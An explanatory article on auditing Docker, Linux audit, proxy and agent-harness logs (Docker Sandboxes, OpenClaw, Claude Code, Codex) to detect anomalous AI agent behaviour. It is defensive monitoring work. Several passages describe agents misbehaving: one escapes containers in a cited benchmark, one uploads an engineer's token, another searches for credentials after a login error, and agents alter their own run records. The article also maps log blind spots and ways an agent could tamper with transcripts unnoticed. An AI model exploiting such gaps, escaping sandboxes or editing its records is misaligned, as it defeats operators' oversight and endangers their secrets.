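# Auditing container logs to detect anomalous behaviour by AI agents

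## Background: AI agents, containers and logs

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program carries out each action the model specifies and returns the result to the model. Many agents write and run software, so they need a command line, a file system and often the internet. Their operators commonly confine them to a container, which is a group of processes with its own view of files, network and users. Auditing container logs means reading records from the container, its host machine, the network and the agent's own software to find out what the agent did and whether any of it deserves attention. Security staff have long done similar work on servers and their human users. Agents make this work harder in one respect, because the model generates its commands during the run and nobody can list beforehand what a normal run will contain.

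### The agent loop

The program around the model is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running a shell command. If it returns a tool call, the harness carries out the action, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

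The model only produces text, and every action on the computer goes through the harness. The harness records each tool call as two entries. In Bolin's example, the first entry holds an identifier, the tool's name (`shell`), the working directory and the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The second holds the same identifier and the command's output. The transcript is the full sequence of prompts, model output, tool calls and results. It is a natural place for an auditor to start because it contains the task in plain language next to the actions.

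A transcript can still mislead an auditor about what an agent achieved. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, separates the transcript from the outcome, meaning the actual state of things when the run ends. For example, a booking agent may finish by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. An auditor who keeps only the last prompt of a long Codex run also loses the early steps, because Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute once it passes a set size.

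### What a container isolates and what it shares

Docker is a widely used program for creating and running containers. It relies on features of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages processes, memory, files and devices. According to Docker's security documentation, each new container gets a set of namespaces and control groups. Namespaces restrict what a process can see. A process in one container cannot see processes in another container or on the host, and each container has its own network stack. Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container can use. Docker also withholds many of the powers that the root user, the administrator, would have on an ordinary machine. The documentation also warns that the default settings may isolate a container incompletely, either on their own or in combination with a kernel flaw.

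All the containers on a host share one kernel, as Red Hat, a Linux vendor, notes in its advice on hardening containers. A process in a container is therefore an ordinary process of the host that can see only part of the system. To open a file, start another program or make a network connection, it has to send the kernel a request, called a system call. A recorder attached to the host's kernel can log these calls for every container on the machine, without installing anything inside the containers or needing the agent's cooperation. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds that the system-call interface changes slowly while agent software changes quickly, so a recorder built on system calls is less likely to break when the agent is updated.

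Administrators today usually attach such a recorder with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel without changing the kernel's own code. An administrator loads the program and attaches it to a hook, such as the start of a system call, and the kernel runs it each time that event occurs. The program can record which process made the call and with what arguments. Before accepting a program, the kernel verifies that it will always finish and will not read or write memory out of bounds. The *eBPF Documentation* notes that this verification checks whether a program is safe, not what it is meant to do. A recorder can therefore pass even if it omits the system calls an auditor most needs.

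Recording from the kernel also assumes that the agent has not taken control of the kernel. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption for its own eBPF recorder. The assumption matters because agents commonly run in Docker containers, and *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview saturates its public benchmark of container escapes. An agent that gained administrator rights on the host could stop the recorder or edit its files, so it is a good idea to copy logs to another machine as the recorder writes them.

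Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) describes Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs each agent session in a small virtual machine with its own kernel and its own copy of Docker's background service. This isolates the agent more strongly, but a system-call recorder on the host doesn't receive the agent's system calls, because they go to the virtual machine's kernel. The operator has to place another recorder inside the virtual machine or do without a record of those calls.

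### One command, several records

Suppose a user asks an agent to plot some data, and the model's next output is a tool call for the shell command `pip install matplotlib`, which installs a Python package for drawing charts. The harness records the call in the transcript and passes the command into the container, for instance with `docker exec`, which starts a new process in a running container. That process is a shell, which then starts pip, the Python package installer. To launch a program on Linux, a process makes a copy of itself (fork), and the copy loads the new program in place of the old one (exec).

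The pip process reads its settings and checks which packages are already installed, which takes many system calls to open and read files. It then uses a name server to look up the address of the package index and opens a network connection to that address with the system call `connect`. After that, pip downloads the package, writes the new files to disk and exits. The harness adds any text pip printed to the transcript and sends it to the model, which can then request the next action.

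By this point the transcript contains one tool call and one result. A recorder in the kernel may have thousands of entries for the same few seconds, and a name server or proxy outside the container may have a line or two with a time and a destination. Only the transcript gives the reason for the act, but it leaves out most of the detail that the kernel records. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that is asked to tidy up some code, reads a web page containing hidden instructions and inserts a backdoor. A monitor of tool calls might record only that a script ran successfully, and a monitor of system calls only that a shell wrote to a file, so each entry would look normal on its own.

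Some activity never reaches the transcript. For example, pip runs build scripts when it installs certain packages, and the transcript includes only what those scripts print. Cui and colleagues note that an agent's own trace can lack activity such as scripts generated during the run, compiled programs and background child processes. To follow such activity, their recorder marks every process that descends from the agent, every ordinary file that a marked process writes, and every process that later reads a marked file. In a controlled test, it recovered a chain of events, running from one process to another through a file, that was missing from the agent's own trace. The test covered a single staged scenario, so it shows that the gap exists but not how often it matters in ordinary use.

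The same recorder updates its marks only when an operation succeeds, which works for tracing where data went because a refused read moves no data. An auditor looking for attempts to reach forbidden resources also needs records of refused operations, and should check whether a given recorder keeps them.

The harness uses an identifier to link each tool call to its result, but system-call entries do not include it. They include a process number and a time, which an auditor can use to match them to tool calls. Process ancestry can also help when the harness runs inside the container and starts the commands itself. With `docker exec`, the new process descends from Docker's processes rather than the harness, so the auditor has to rely on times and the text of the command.

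### Forbidden, unusual and harmful acts

Once the records are in order, the auditor has to decide whether to look for acts that are forbidden, unusual or harmful. A forbidden act breaks a set rule, such as a ban on connecting to other machines in the company. An unusual act departs from a baseline, which is a description of normal behaviour that the auditor compares new behaviour with. A harmful act does damage, for instance by destroying someone's work or leaking a secret. An act can easily be one of these without being the others, though people often call all three "suspicious".

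An action can be unauthorised but harmless. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, a manual from the US standards agency, gives the example of a person who mistypes a computer's address and so tries to connect to a different system without authorisation. An AI agent can make the same mistake by getting one character of a host name wrong.

Installing matplotlib may be unusual but harmless. If the agent has never installed a package in this project, the download, the new files and the new network destination all depart from the baseline, but the agent needs all three to make the user's chart. Some systems have rules that allow such installations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check on the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The check allows the agent to install packages that the project already lists as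 requirements.

Harm can begin with a permitted act, such as reading a credential. An agent that deploys a program has to read the deployment password, and the system call that opens the file looks the same whether the agent then deploys the program or sends the password somewhere else. Anthropic's internal log of incidents includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic's check permits standard uses of credentials, but blocks an agent that meets a login error and starts searching settings and configuration files for other tokens. The warning sign is the search after the failed login, which a log entry for a single file would not reveal.

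These differences determine how much evidence the auditor needs. Finding a forbidden act takes a written rule and a log entry that matches it. Finding an unusual act takes a record of past behaviour, which can be misleading. A job that runs once a month will look abnormal against a baseline built from two weeks of logs, and any misbehaviour during those two weeks becomes part of the baseline. Harm is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what the user wanted and on what happened afterwards. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its check had let through, it found that in most of them the check had correctly identified the dangerous operation but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not obviously agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

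### False positives, missed cases and the time of the check

Detection can go wrong in two ways. In log monitoring, a false positive is an alert raised by harmless behaviour; NIST's *False Positive* glossary entry includes the definition "incorrectly classifying benign activity as malicious". The alert on the mistyped address is a false positive, even though its rule worked as written. A false negative, or missed case, is harmful behaviour that raises no alert.

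Reducing either false positives or missed cases usually increases the other. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, a fast first filter, tuned to block when in doubt, wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees and missed 6.6% of a separate set of actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first one flags, cut false positives to 0.4% but raised missed cases to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, about nine of them missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

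Anthropic's check runs before each action, so it can prevent the damage. Live alerting is weaker because it notifies a person while the agent keeps running, and the action may be finished before anyone reads the alert. Alerts typically contain only basic information, as NIST notes, so the reader has to check the stored records to learn more. Both methods are limited because they have to judge an action by what has happened so far.

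Asking a person to approve each action is not clearly more reliable than using an automatic check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where one approval request had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not risking their own code, so an engineer working on a live system might be more careful. That difference less easily explains why refusals fell within the sessions, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

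Review after a run has ended cannot prevent harm, but the reviewer can see the whole run and connect a permitted read of a password with an upload half an hour later. Anthropic also reviewed Claude Code sessions in this way, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so part of the gap may be due to who chose each mode and for what work.

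Later review also requires records that outlive the container. Docker advertises that if an agent goes off track, the operator can delete its sandbox and start a new one within seconds. Any log stored only inside the sandbox is deleted with it.

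## What Docker and the Linux host record about one agent run

An operator who wants records that outlive the container can draw on Docker, the Linux host and the network, and each of them covers a different part of a run. A small example makes the differences easier to see. A harness on a Linux host starts a container in the background. The container's main process does nothing but wait (`sleep infinity`), and the harness sends in each of the agent's commands with `docker exec`. The agent runs as an ordinary user, not as root. While repairing a Python project, it issues four commands:

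- `pip install -r requirements.txt`, which installs the project's dependencies
- `pytest`, which runs the tests
- `cat /srv/deploy/credentials`, which tries to print a file that only root may read
- `curl https://example.com`, which tries to fetch a page from an address the operator has not approved

The kernel refuses the read. The fetch also fails, because the container can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program that forwards network traffic. The operator has set this proxy to forward requests only to the Python package index. A complete transcript would contain all four commands and both error messages. The other sources are useful when the auditor has no transcript or wants to check one.

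### Container output and logging drivers

The output of `docker logs` would be empty for this run. Docker's *View container logs* explains that the command shows the standard output and standard error of the container's endpoint command, meaning the text its main process would print in a terminal. Here the main process prints nothing. Pip's progress messages, the test results and the two errors all come from processes that `docker exec` started, and their output doesn't go to the container's log.

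In *TIL*, the programmer aphilas describes running into this gap with a container whose main process printed "Hello from Parent". A second command, started in the background with Docker Compose's version of `docker exec`, printed "Hello from Child". Only "Hello from Parent" reached the logs, because the main process wrote to a pipe that led to Docker's logging code, while the second command wrote to a separate terminal device.

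The output of commands that run in the foreground also bypasses the log. According to the source code of Moby, the open-source project behind Docker Engine, the daemon (Docker's background service) sends this output to the program that requested the command. In the example that program is the harness, so if the harness doesn't save the test results, `docker logs` can't supply them.

If the operator instead runs the harness as the container's main process, `docker logs` shows whatever the harness prints, which might be a full account of each tool call or a single line at the end. This output is weak evidence if the agent can alter the harness, because the harness determines what is logged.

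A logging driver stores the output. Docker's *Configure logging drivers* says that the default driver, `json-file`, doesn't rotate logs (start new files and discard old ones), so a container that writes a lot of output can fill the disk. Docker recommends the `local` driver for most uses. Docker's *Local file logging driver* says that this driver keeps 100 MB of messages per container by default, in five files of 20 MB, and removes the oldest file when it needs room. An agent that runs a noisy test suite often enough will unintentionally push its own early output out of the log.

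Two other settings can leave gaps in the logs. The `none` driver stores nothing. In non-blocking mode, Docker holds messages in a buffer, 1 MB by default, and drops new ones when the buffer is full. Existing containers keep their old settings when an administrator changes the default driver, so two containers on one host may have very different amounts of history.

### Docker events

`docker events` is more useful for this run because it reports what the daemon did with each container. It has event types for creating, starting, stopping and destroying a container, and for running further commands inside it. A command that the harness sends with `docker exec` normally produces three events, `exec_create`, `exec_start` and `exec_die`. In Moby's code, the first two include the full command line, and an identifier called `execID` links the events. `exec_die` adds the exit code, which is zero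 if the program finished successfully.

If the harness passes its commands through a shell, the attempt to read the credentials file would therefore appear as `exec_create: sh -c cat /srv/deploy/credentials`. The install would end with exit code 0, as would the tests if they passed. The failed read and fetch would end with nonzero codes, but these don't explain why they failed. For example, `cat` returns 1 both when it lacks permission to open a file and when the file doesn't exist.

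Docker's events record only the command that Docker itself launches. If `pytest` runs a test that opens the credentials file, the event still contains just `pytest`. Some harnesses keep one shell open and feed it commands through standard input, so an auditor would find a single `bash` event for the whole run. The same happens with a script piped into Python.

The event also omits some of the command's settings. The `--privileged` option of `docker exec` gives, in Docker's words, "extended privileges to the command", but Moby's code does not add this setting to the event, so a privileged command looks identical to an ordinary one with the same text. Moby also emits `exec_start` before it asks the container runtime to launch the program, so this event shows only that Docker received the request. `exec_die` is better evidence that the program ran.

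Docker returns only the last 256 events. Each command produces three, so the limit covers about 85 commands, or fewer if other containers on the host are also producing events. An auditor who first runs `docker events` after an incident may therefore find the early part of a long run missing. Leaving the command running from the start, with JSON output, and saving the stream to another machine prevents this loss.

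Docker emits a `network connect` event when it attaches a container to one of its virtual networks, which it does when the container starts. `docker events` has no event type for the agent's connections to outside addresses.

### The daemon log and `docker diff`

The daemon also logs its own operation. Administrators use this log to diagnose faults in Docker and can print it on Linux with `journalctl -xu docker.service`, according to Docker's *Read the daemon logs*. The default level of detail is `info`, but Moby logs the start of a `docker exec` command only at the more detailed `debug` level, so that line would be missing for all four commands under default settings. Even with debugging on, the line contains the identifiers of the command and the container but not the command itself. The daemon log is mainly useful for explaining gaps in other records, such as those caused by the daemon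 restarting halfway through a run.

`docker diff` lists the files and directories that have changed since the container was created, marking each one A for added, D for deleted or C for changed. In the example, the install would add hundreds or thousands of package files, and the tests might add some cache files. The attempt to read the credentials would leave no mark, even if it had succeeded, because reading a file doesn't change it. The fetch would leave none either, because `curl` prints the page to the terminal by default instead of saving it.

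The `docker diff` list has no times, file contents or process names. It compares two states, so a script that the agent wrote, ran and deleted would not appear. It also covers only the container's own file system, so it misses the agent's edits to the code when the operator shares the project directory with the host, which is common. Even so, it is a quick way to find changes that the task doesn't explain, such as a modified system program after a job that should only have touched Python packages. The auditor has to run the command before anyone removes the container.

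### Linux audit records

The Linux audit system is part of the kernel and writes a record whenever a system call matches a rule. An administrator chooses the rules, and without suitable ones the audit log would contain almost nothing about this run. Recording every file that pip opens would produce too many records for the auditor to review, so suppose the administrator records only every program launch, every attempt to open a file that the kernel refused for lack of permission, and every `connect` call. The records for each match include the process number, the parent's process number, the user number, the program's name and whether the call succeeded.

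The install would produce launch records for the shell, pip and any compilers or build scripts that pip started, which is more than `docker events` provides. The tests would produce a launch record for `pytest` and one for each program that the tests run. The attempt to open the credentials file would produce a launch record with the path among its arguments, followed by a record of the refused `openat` call with the error code for "permission denied". If the agent had tried to open the file from inside a Python script, the launch record would contain only the script's name, but the refused call would still be recorded.

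These rules would not record a successful read. To record one, the administrator would need a rule for that particular file, which would also produce a record each time a legitimate deployment opened the file.

The fetch could mislead an auditor who looked only at `connect` calls. In this set-up, `curl` connects to the proxy and sends it a request for `example.com`, which the proxy blocks. The kernel therefore records a successful connection to the proxy's numeric address. Only the launch record, which includes the arguments of `curl`, contains the address the agent tried to reach.

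### Matching an audit record to a container

Ordinary audit records do not name the container, because Docker builds containers out of separate kernel features and the kernel "has no concept of a container at all", as the Linux development news site LWN wrote in 2016. The path in a record does not identify the container either, because it is the path that the process used, and every container can have its own `/etc/passwd`.

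Kernel developers have tried for years to link audit events to containers. A proposal on the linux-audit mailing list would have the program that manages containers register a 64-bit number for each one, which the kernel could use to track where an event came from. The patches had reached their eleventh version by January 2021 (Briggs, 2021). Radix Linux's list of recent changes to the kernel's audit header, which runs to February 2026, does not include them. In July 2026, Salaün (2026) proposed a narrower change that would add a new type of audit data, for use by the kernel's security modules, that records a namespace's type and number. This would help with some records but would not give every audit record a container name.

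In the meantime, auditors can work from process numbers. A `docker exec` command joins the existing container's namespaces and control groups, and the daemon is not the parent of a container's main process, as Ivan, in *Deep Dive*, explains. A small helper called a shim sits between them. The process listing that aphilas published shows how this helps: the container's main process and the command that aphilas added later both have the same parent, process 31459. An auditor can apply this to the example in three steps:

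1. When the container starts, note the host's process number for its main process, which `docker inspect` reports, and the number of that process's parent.
2. In the audit log, find the program launches with that parent. These are the shells that the harness started with `docker exec`.
3. Follow the parent numbers down from each shell to pip, `pytest` and whatever they started.

Linux reuses process IDs, so the auditor also has to check the timestamps. When a process's parent exits, the process gets a new parent, which breaks the chain of parent processes for some background programs. To match a shell to a particular tool call, the auditor can convert both logs to one time zone and look for an `exec_start` event with the same command text at the same time.

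Another method compares namespaces. Linux lists the namespace numbers of each running process under `/proc`, and a message to the linux-audit mailing list (2015) suggests joining six of them into one searchable string, which all processes in a typical container would share. The entry under `/proc` disappears when the process ends, so a collector has to read the numbers while the process is alive. This is difficult for `cat`, which finishes within milliseconds. Linux can also reuse the numbers, as Salaün points out. Recorders built on eBPF, such as Falco, can look up the container as the event happens.

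### Egress logs

An egress log records outgoing traffic, ideally at a point the agent can't reach. Its contents depend on which machine keeps it. A name server can log the names that programs look up, and a firewall can log numeric addresses and ports. A proxy can log the host name and port that a program requested, which is usually the most readable form. NVIDIA describes a fuller log in OpenShell, its software for running agents in sandboxes. Each entry contains the destination host and port, the program that made the connection, and whether it was allowed or denied, with a reason for each denial.

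In the example, the install would appear in the proxy's log as a series of permitted connections to the package index. The tests would appear only if one of them used the network, and the attempt to access the credentials file would not appear. The fetch would appear as a refused request for `example.com` on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

If several containers reach the proxy through the same host address, the log entry may not show which one made the request. A program name narrows down the source, but a build script that pip runs and a script that the agent wrote might both appear as `python3`.

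The table sets out what each source would contain, assuming default settings for Docker and the three audit rules above.

| Source | Install dependencies | Run tests | Try to read credentials | Try to contact `example.com` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `docker logs` | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| `docker events` | Command, exit code 0 | Command, exit code | Command with path, nonzero exit code | Command with address, nonzero exit code |
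| Daemon log | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| `docker diff` | Added package files | Cache files, if any | Nothing | Nothing |
| Linux audit records | Pip and the programs it started; connections to the proxy | `pytest` and the programs it started | `cat` with path; refused attempt to open the file | `curl` with address; successful connection to the proxy |
| Proxy's egress log | Permitted connections to the package index | Nothing, unless a test uses the network | Nothing | Refused request for `example.com:443` |

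An operator with little time would do best to save the `docker events` stream and the proxy log. Both are short, and together they contain all four commands and the refused connection. The audit rules take more work to set up and read, but they are the only source in the table that would reveal an attempt to access the credentials file from inside a script.

### The audit log of Docker Sandboxes

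Docker Sandboxes, which runs each agent in a virtual machine, has a log of a different kind. A daemon on the developer's computer writes a record each time it checks a request from a sandbox against the organisation's policy, and it also records the start and end of its own sessions. Docker's *Local audit logs* gives an example from May 2026 in which an agent tries to reach the same address as in the worked run:

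| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `audit_event_id` | A long random identifier | Unique to this record |
| `timestamp` | 28 May 2026, 19:15:00.728933 UTC | When Docker recorded the event |
| `schema_version` | `1.82.0` | Version of the record format |
| `category` | `AUDIT_CATEGORY_EVALUATION` | A policy decision, as opposed to a session starting or ending |
| `decision` | `AUDIT_DECISION_DENY` | The policy did not permit the request |
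| `username`, `user_email` | `jordandoe` and an email address | The person signed in to Docker |
| `org_id`, `org_name` | An identifier and `Acme Inc` | The organisation whose policy applied |
| `audit_session_id` | A long random identifier | The daemon session that produced the record |
| `resource_id` | `example.com:443` | The host and port requested |
| `os`, `hostname` | `macos`, `host-machine` | The developer's computer |
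| `client_name`, `app_version` | `sbx`, `v0.31.0` | The Docker component and its version |
| `deny_reason` | No applicable policies for a TCP connection to `example.com:443` | Why Docker denied the request |
| `action_type`, `network_egress` | `network_egress`, with protocol `tcp` | An outgoing network connection |
| `agent` | `claude` | The agent involved, when Docker knows it |

The reason given for the denial, "no applicable policies", means that no rule allowed the address. The request may have been denied without anyone having judged `example.com` dangerous or considered it at all. The current format makes this clearer with a field called `policy_denial_code`, which distinguishes a request that matched a deny rule from one that no rule allowed.

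`audit_session_id` identifies a run of the daemon, not a run of the agent, so two sandboxes working at the same time can share it. Newer records add `sandbox_id`, which stays the same when a sandbox restarts. The published fields do not include a tool-call identifier, so the auditor again has to match records to tool calls by time.

Docker's current reference includes a second denied connection, dated October 2026, that shows why an auditor should not rely on the `decision` field alone. The reference describes it as a request that a rule blocked, but the record's `enforcement_mode` is `audit`, which the reference also defines as recording decisions without enforcing policy. An auditor who finds such a record should look for the failed connection in the transcript or a network log before concluding that the request was blocked.

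### What the Sandboxes log leaves out

The records contain only metadata. They leave out prompts, the agent's output and parameter values, although parameter names may appear. This protects private code and passwords, but an auditor can't tell from the log why the agent tried to reach `example.com`.

According to Docker's *Audit logs*, the records cover only sandboxes on developers' own machines; cloud sandboxes have a separate log for network decisions. A local sandbox produces records only when the user is signed in, has a licence for AI Governance (a paid Docker product), and belongs to an organisation that is enforcing a policy. A developer with no records may therefore have had no activity to record, or may lack a licence. The command `sbx policy ls` shows whether an organisation's policy is in effect on a given machine.

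This log would probably record two of the four commands in the worked run. The install would appear as permitted connections to the package index, and the fetch as a denial. Running the tests requires no policy decision unless a test uses the network. The log has a record type for file access, but the virtual machine's kernel refuses the read in this example because of ordinary file permissions, not Docker's policy.

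The daemon first writes records to a temporary file. It completes the file after five minutes, 1,000 events or 50 MiB, whichever comes first, or when it shuts down cleanly. Docker advises setting log collectors to ignore the temporary files, so an alert based on the completed files can arrive five minutes late, and a crash may leave the last few records in a file that no collector reads. Docker never deletes the completed files, but they are stored in the developer's home directory, where anyone using that account could presumably change them. According to *Audit logging*, an earlier version of Docker's documentation, the records stayed on the developer's machine. Organisations can now also send them to Docker Cloud, which keeps them for 90 days.

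### What a denied request proves

A denial is good evidence that a process in the sandbox requested a particular host and port at a particular time and, if `enforcement_mode` is `enforce`, that Docker blocked the connection. It is much weaker evidence about the agent. An install script might have tried to send usage statistics to the package's maker, or a test might have used `example.com` as a placeholder, and the model may never have mentioned the address. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs the transcript or a record of which process made the request.

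Docker denies some requests for reasons unrelated to the destination. Its denial codes include ones for an expired copy of the policy, a policy that failed to load, a malformed request and a user who belongs to several organisations. In these cases Docker denies the request as a precaution, even if the agent uses the address every day. A sudden run of denials across many developers is therefore more likely to come from a policy fault than from a misbehaving agent, and sorting by `policy_denial_code` would quickly separate the two.

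Docker (2026) argues in its August announcement that a log collector can reconstruct permitted actions but that "nothing outside the enforcement point can see" the ones that were denied or held for a person's approval. This is true of a tool call that a check stops before anything runs, but not of every denied or held action. In the worked run, `curl` starts and leaves a command line, a nonzero exit code and an error message in the transcript. Those records don't include the rule behind the refusal, which would help an auditor tell whether a control worked or the remote server was down.

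### Why a permitted destination looks ordinary

Suppose instead that the agent had read the credentials and sent them to an approved address, such as the site that hosts the project's code. The audit log would record a permitted connection with its host, port and protocol. A routine download from the same site would produce the same record, apart from the identifier and time. The policy would permit both connections because it checks where traffic goes, and the site is approved.

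Docker can also check individual web requests, and it then records the method and the path. If the agent uploads code to a stranger's project on an approved site, for example, the path may contain the stranger's account name. But the record omits the request body and the query string (the part of an address after the question mark), so it would not show a password that an agent could place in either one.

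The set of permitted destinations can also grow during a run. If a policy requires approval for an address, Docker blocks the first request and asks the user. If the user agrees, Docker writes a second record with the same `approval_request_id`, and the approval covers later requests from that sandbox. An auditor who finds a suspicious transfer should therefore find the earlier approval and check what the agent was doing when the user gave it.

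The amount of data sent out would be a useful clue, since a job that normally downloads packages has little need to send 40 MB. Docker's published fields for network decisions include no byte counts, so an operator who wants them has to get them from a proxy or firewall.

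## What an agent records about itself: the files OpenClaw leaves

Docker, the kernel and the proxy recorded what the agent did in the worked run, but not why. Any record of the reason is usually in the files that the agent's own software writes. OpenClaw is a good example because its files have been examined unusually closely. It is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat services such as Telegram and WhatsApp. Its harness is an always-on service called the gateway, which passes messages to a model and carries out tool calls such as running shell commands, browsing the web and sending email. The gateway can run shell commands inside a Docker container.

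### How the investigators worked

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) set out to catalogue the traces that OpenClaw leaves on disk. They installed it on a virtual machine running Debian Linux and read its source code to learn where it might store data. Then they carried out one action at a time, such as installing the program or sending it a request, and copied the whole disk after each one. A script compared each copy with the previous one and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, contents or timestamp. They filtered out Debian's background activity, opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed.

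This method links each file to the action that produced it, but it covers only the disk, not memory or network traffic. The investigators tested only one operating system, and OpenClaw's code was changing quickly, so some file paths may now be different.

The model's variability was a further difficulty. Settings files and the directory layout stayed the same across repeated runs, but the agent's reasoning, choice of tools and notes to itself varied. When asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited `HEARTBEAT.md`, a file of tasks that the agent goes through periodically. An auditor who finds no scheduled job therefore can't conclude that nobody asked for a reminder.

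### What OpenClaw writes to disk

Almost everything is in a hidden directory, `.openclaw`, in the user's home directory. The exception is the runtime log, which OpenClaw writes to `/tmp`.

| Location | Contents |
|---|---|
| `agents/<agent>/sessions/<session>.jsonl` | Transcript of one session |
| `agents/<agent>/sessions/sessions.json` | Index of sessions, with the model and chat channel used |
| `openclaw.json` and its backup copies | Current and earlier settings, including permissions |
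| `workspace/*.md` | Standing instructions, facts about the user, long-term memory |
| `cron/jobs.json` and `cron/runs/` | Scheduled jobs and the history of each |
| `subagents/runs.json` | Register of tasks delegated to sub-agents |
| `/tmp/openclaw/*.log` | Runtime events, including the start and end of tool calls |

The transcript is the most detailed of these files. Each line is an entry with its own identifier and the previous entry's, and the entries include user messages, model output, tool calls and results. The transcript holds more than the user saw in the chat, because OpenClaw forwards only the final answer for some models. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index but only renames the transcript, adding `.deleted` and the time. An auditor can therefore find the transcript by listing the directory, but not by checking the index.

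The log is much shorter-lived. OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours when it starts up or when someone changes the logging settings. Restarting the program after an incident can therefore destroy evidence, and copying `/tmp/openclaw` first avoids this.

Transcripts can also contain the model's reasoning, but OpenClaw can store only what the provider returns. For Claude and Gemini models, this is a summary plus an encrypted block. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they cite research showing that reasoning models often omit what influenced their answers. An auditor can therefore treat a stated reason as a lead to check against the agent's actions.

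### Tool calls, scheduled jobs and sub-agents

Like Codex, OpenClaw records a tool call as a linked pair of entries. If OpenClaw had run the worked example's `cat /srv/deploy/credentials`, the second entry would contain the error message, a timestamp and, in some cases, the exit code and duration. The auditor can read back through the transcript to find the user message that led to the command.

Sometimes there is no such message because a scheduled job started the action. `jobs.json` defines each job, which may run once, at fixed intervals or on a calendar schedule. A separate file records when each job ran and how it ended. Some jobs run in the user's main session and appear in its transcript, but others run in their own sessions, so an auditor who reads only the main transcript would miss what they did.

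OpenClaw's agent can hand part of a task to a sub-agent, a temporary copy of itself with its own transcript. In that transcript, the instructions appear under the role `user` even though the main agent wrote them, so an auditor who reads only that file might attribute them to a person. To find their origin, the auditor can look in the main transcript for a `sessions_spawn` call, which contains the task and the sub-agent's session identifier, or check the index for a `spawnedBy` entry. The register of sub-agents may already be empty, because OpenClaw removes entries when a task ends or, by default, an hour after creating them, but the sub-agent's transcript often remains.

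### A call in the log but not in the transcript

OpenClaw's log entries for tool calls include the same identifiers as the transcript, so an auditor can compare the two. If a call appears in the log but not in the transcript, someone or something may have removed it from the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert treat this as a sign of tampering, not proof. The possibility is worth checking because agents at OpenAI altered the records of their own runs in July 2026.

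The gap can also have an innocent explanation. The call may belong to a sub-agent or a scheduled job with its own transcript, so the auditor should search all the transcripts, including the renamed ones, before suspecting anyone. A crash between the two writes could presumably leave the same gap.

The comparison also misses tampering if the agent changes the text of a command but leaves its identifier in place, or if it deletes the call from both the transcript and the log. Neither is difficult when OpenClaw runs shell commands directly on the machine, because those commands normally run under the same user account that owns both files. After a day or so, the log may be gone, which makes the comparison impossible.

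### What Claude Code and Codex send to a monitoring system

Companies that run many agents usually prefer to collect records centrally. Claude Code and Codex can both export telemetry once someone configures them to. They use OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending telemetry to a monitoring system. The table compares the main events, based on Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* from May.

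| Event | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | Length; text only if switched on | Length; text only if switched on |
| Permission decision | Accepted or rejected, and whether settings, a script or the user decided | Approved or denied, and whether configuration or the user decided |
| Tool result | Tool name, success, duration and size; command and arguments only if switched on | Success, duration and a snippet of the output |

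With export turned on and the other defaults unchanged, Claude Code would report the attempt to read the credentials file as a failed Bash command, with an error category but no command or path. Codex would probably reveal the path, because `cat` prints it in its error message and the snippet would include that message. If the read had succeeded, the snippet might have copied the password into the monitoring system. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that tool details can contain sensitive data, which is a sound reason for the defaults. But a company that never changes them will have trouble investigating incidents.

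Claude Code's most important setting for an auditor is `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`, which adds full shell commands and shortened versions of other arguments. It also shows which command a user or rule rejected. Another setting exports the conversation that Claude Code sends to the model, except for the model's extended reasoning, which Claude Code always removes. Every event includes an identifier for the user's prompt, so an auditor can find everything that followed from one request.

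A developer may have no events because telemetry was switched off or blocked, without anyone intending to hide anything. If Codex runs with network access turned off, its events can't reach the collector. A settings file in a code repository can turn off Claude Code's export unless an administrator has locked it. Codex ignores telemetry settings in project files, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*.

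Both programs also keep transcripts on the developer's machine. Claude Code deletes them after 30 days by default, but the clean-up runs only when someone uses the program. Codex users can turn off local history or limit its size. If the history exceeds the limit, Codex drops the oldest entries first.

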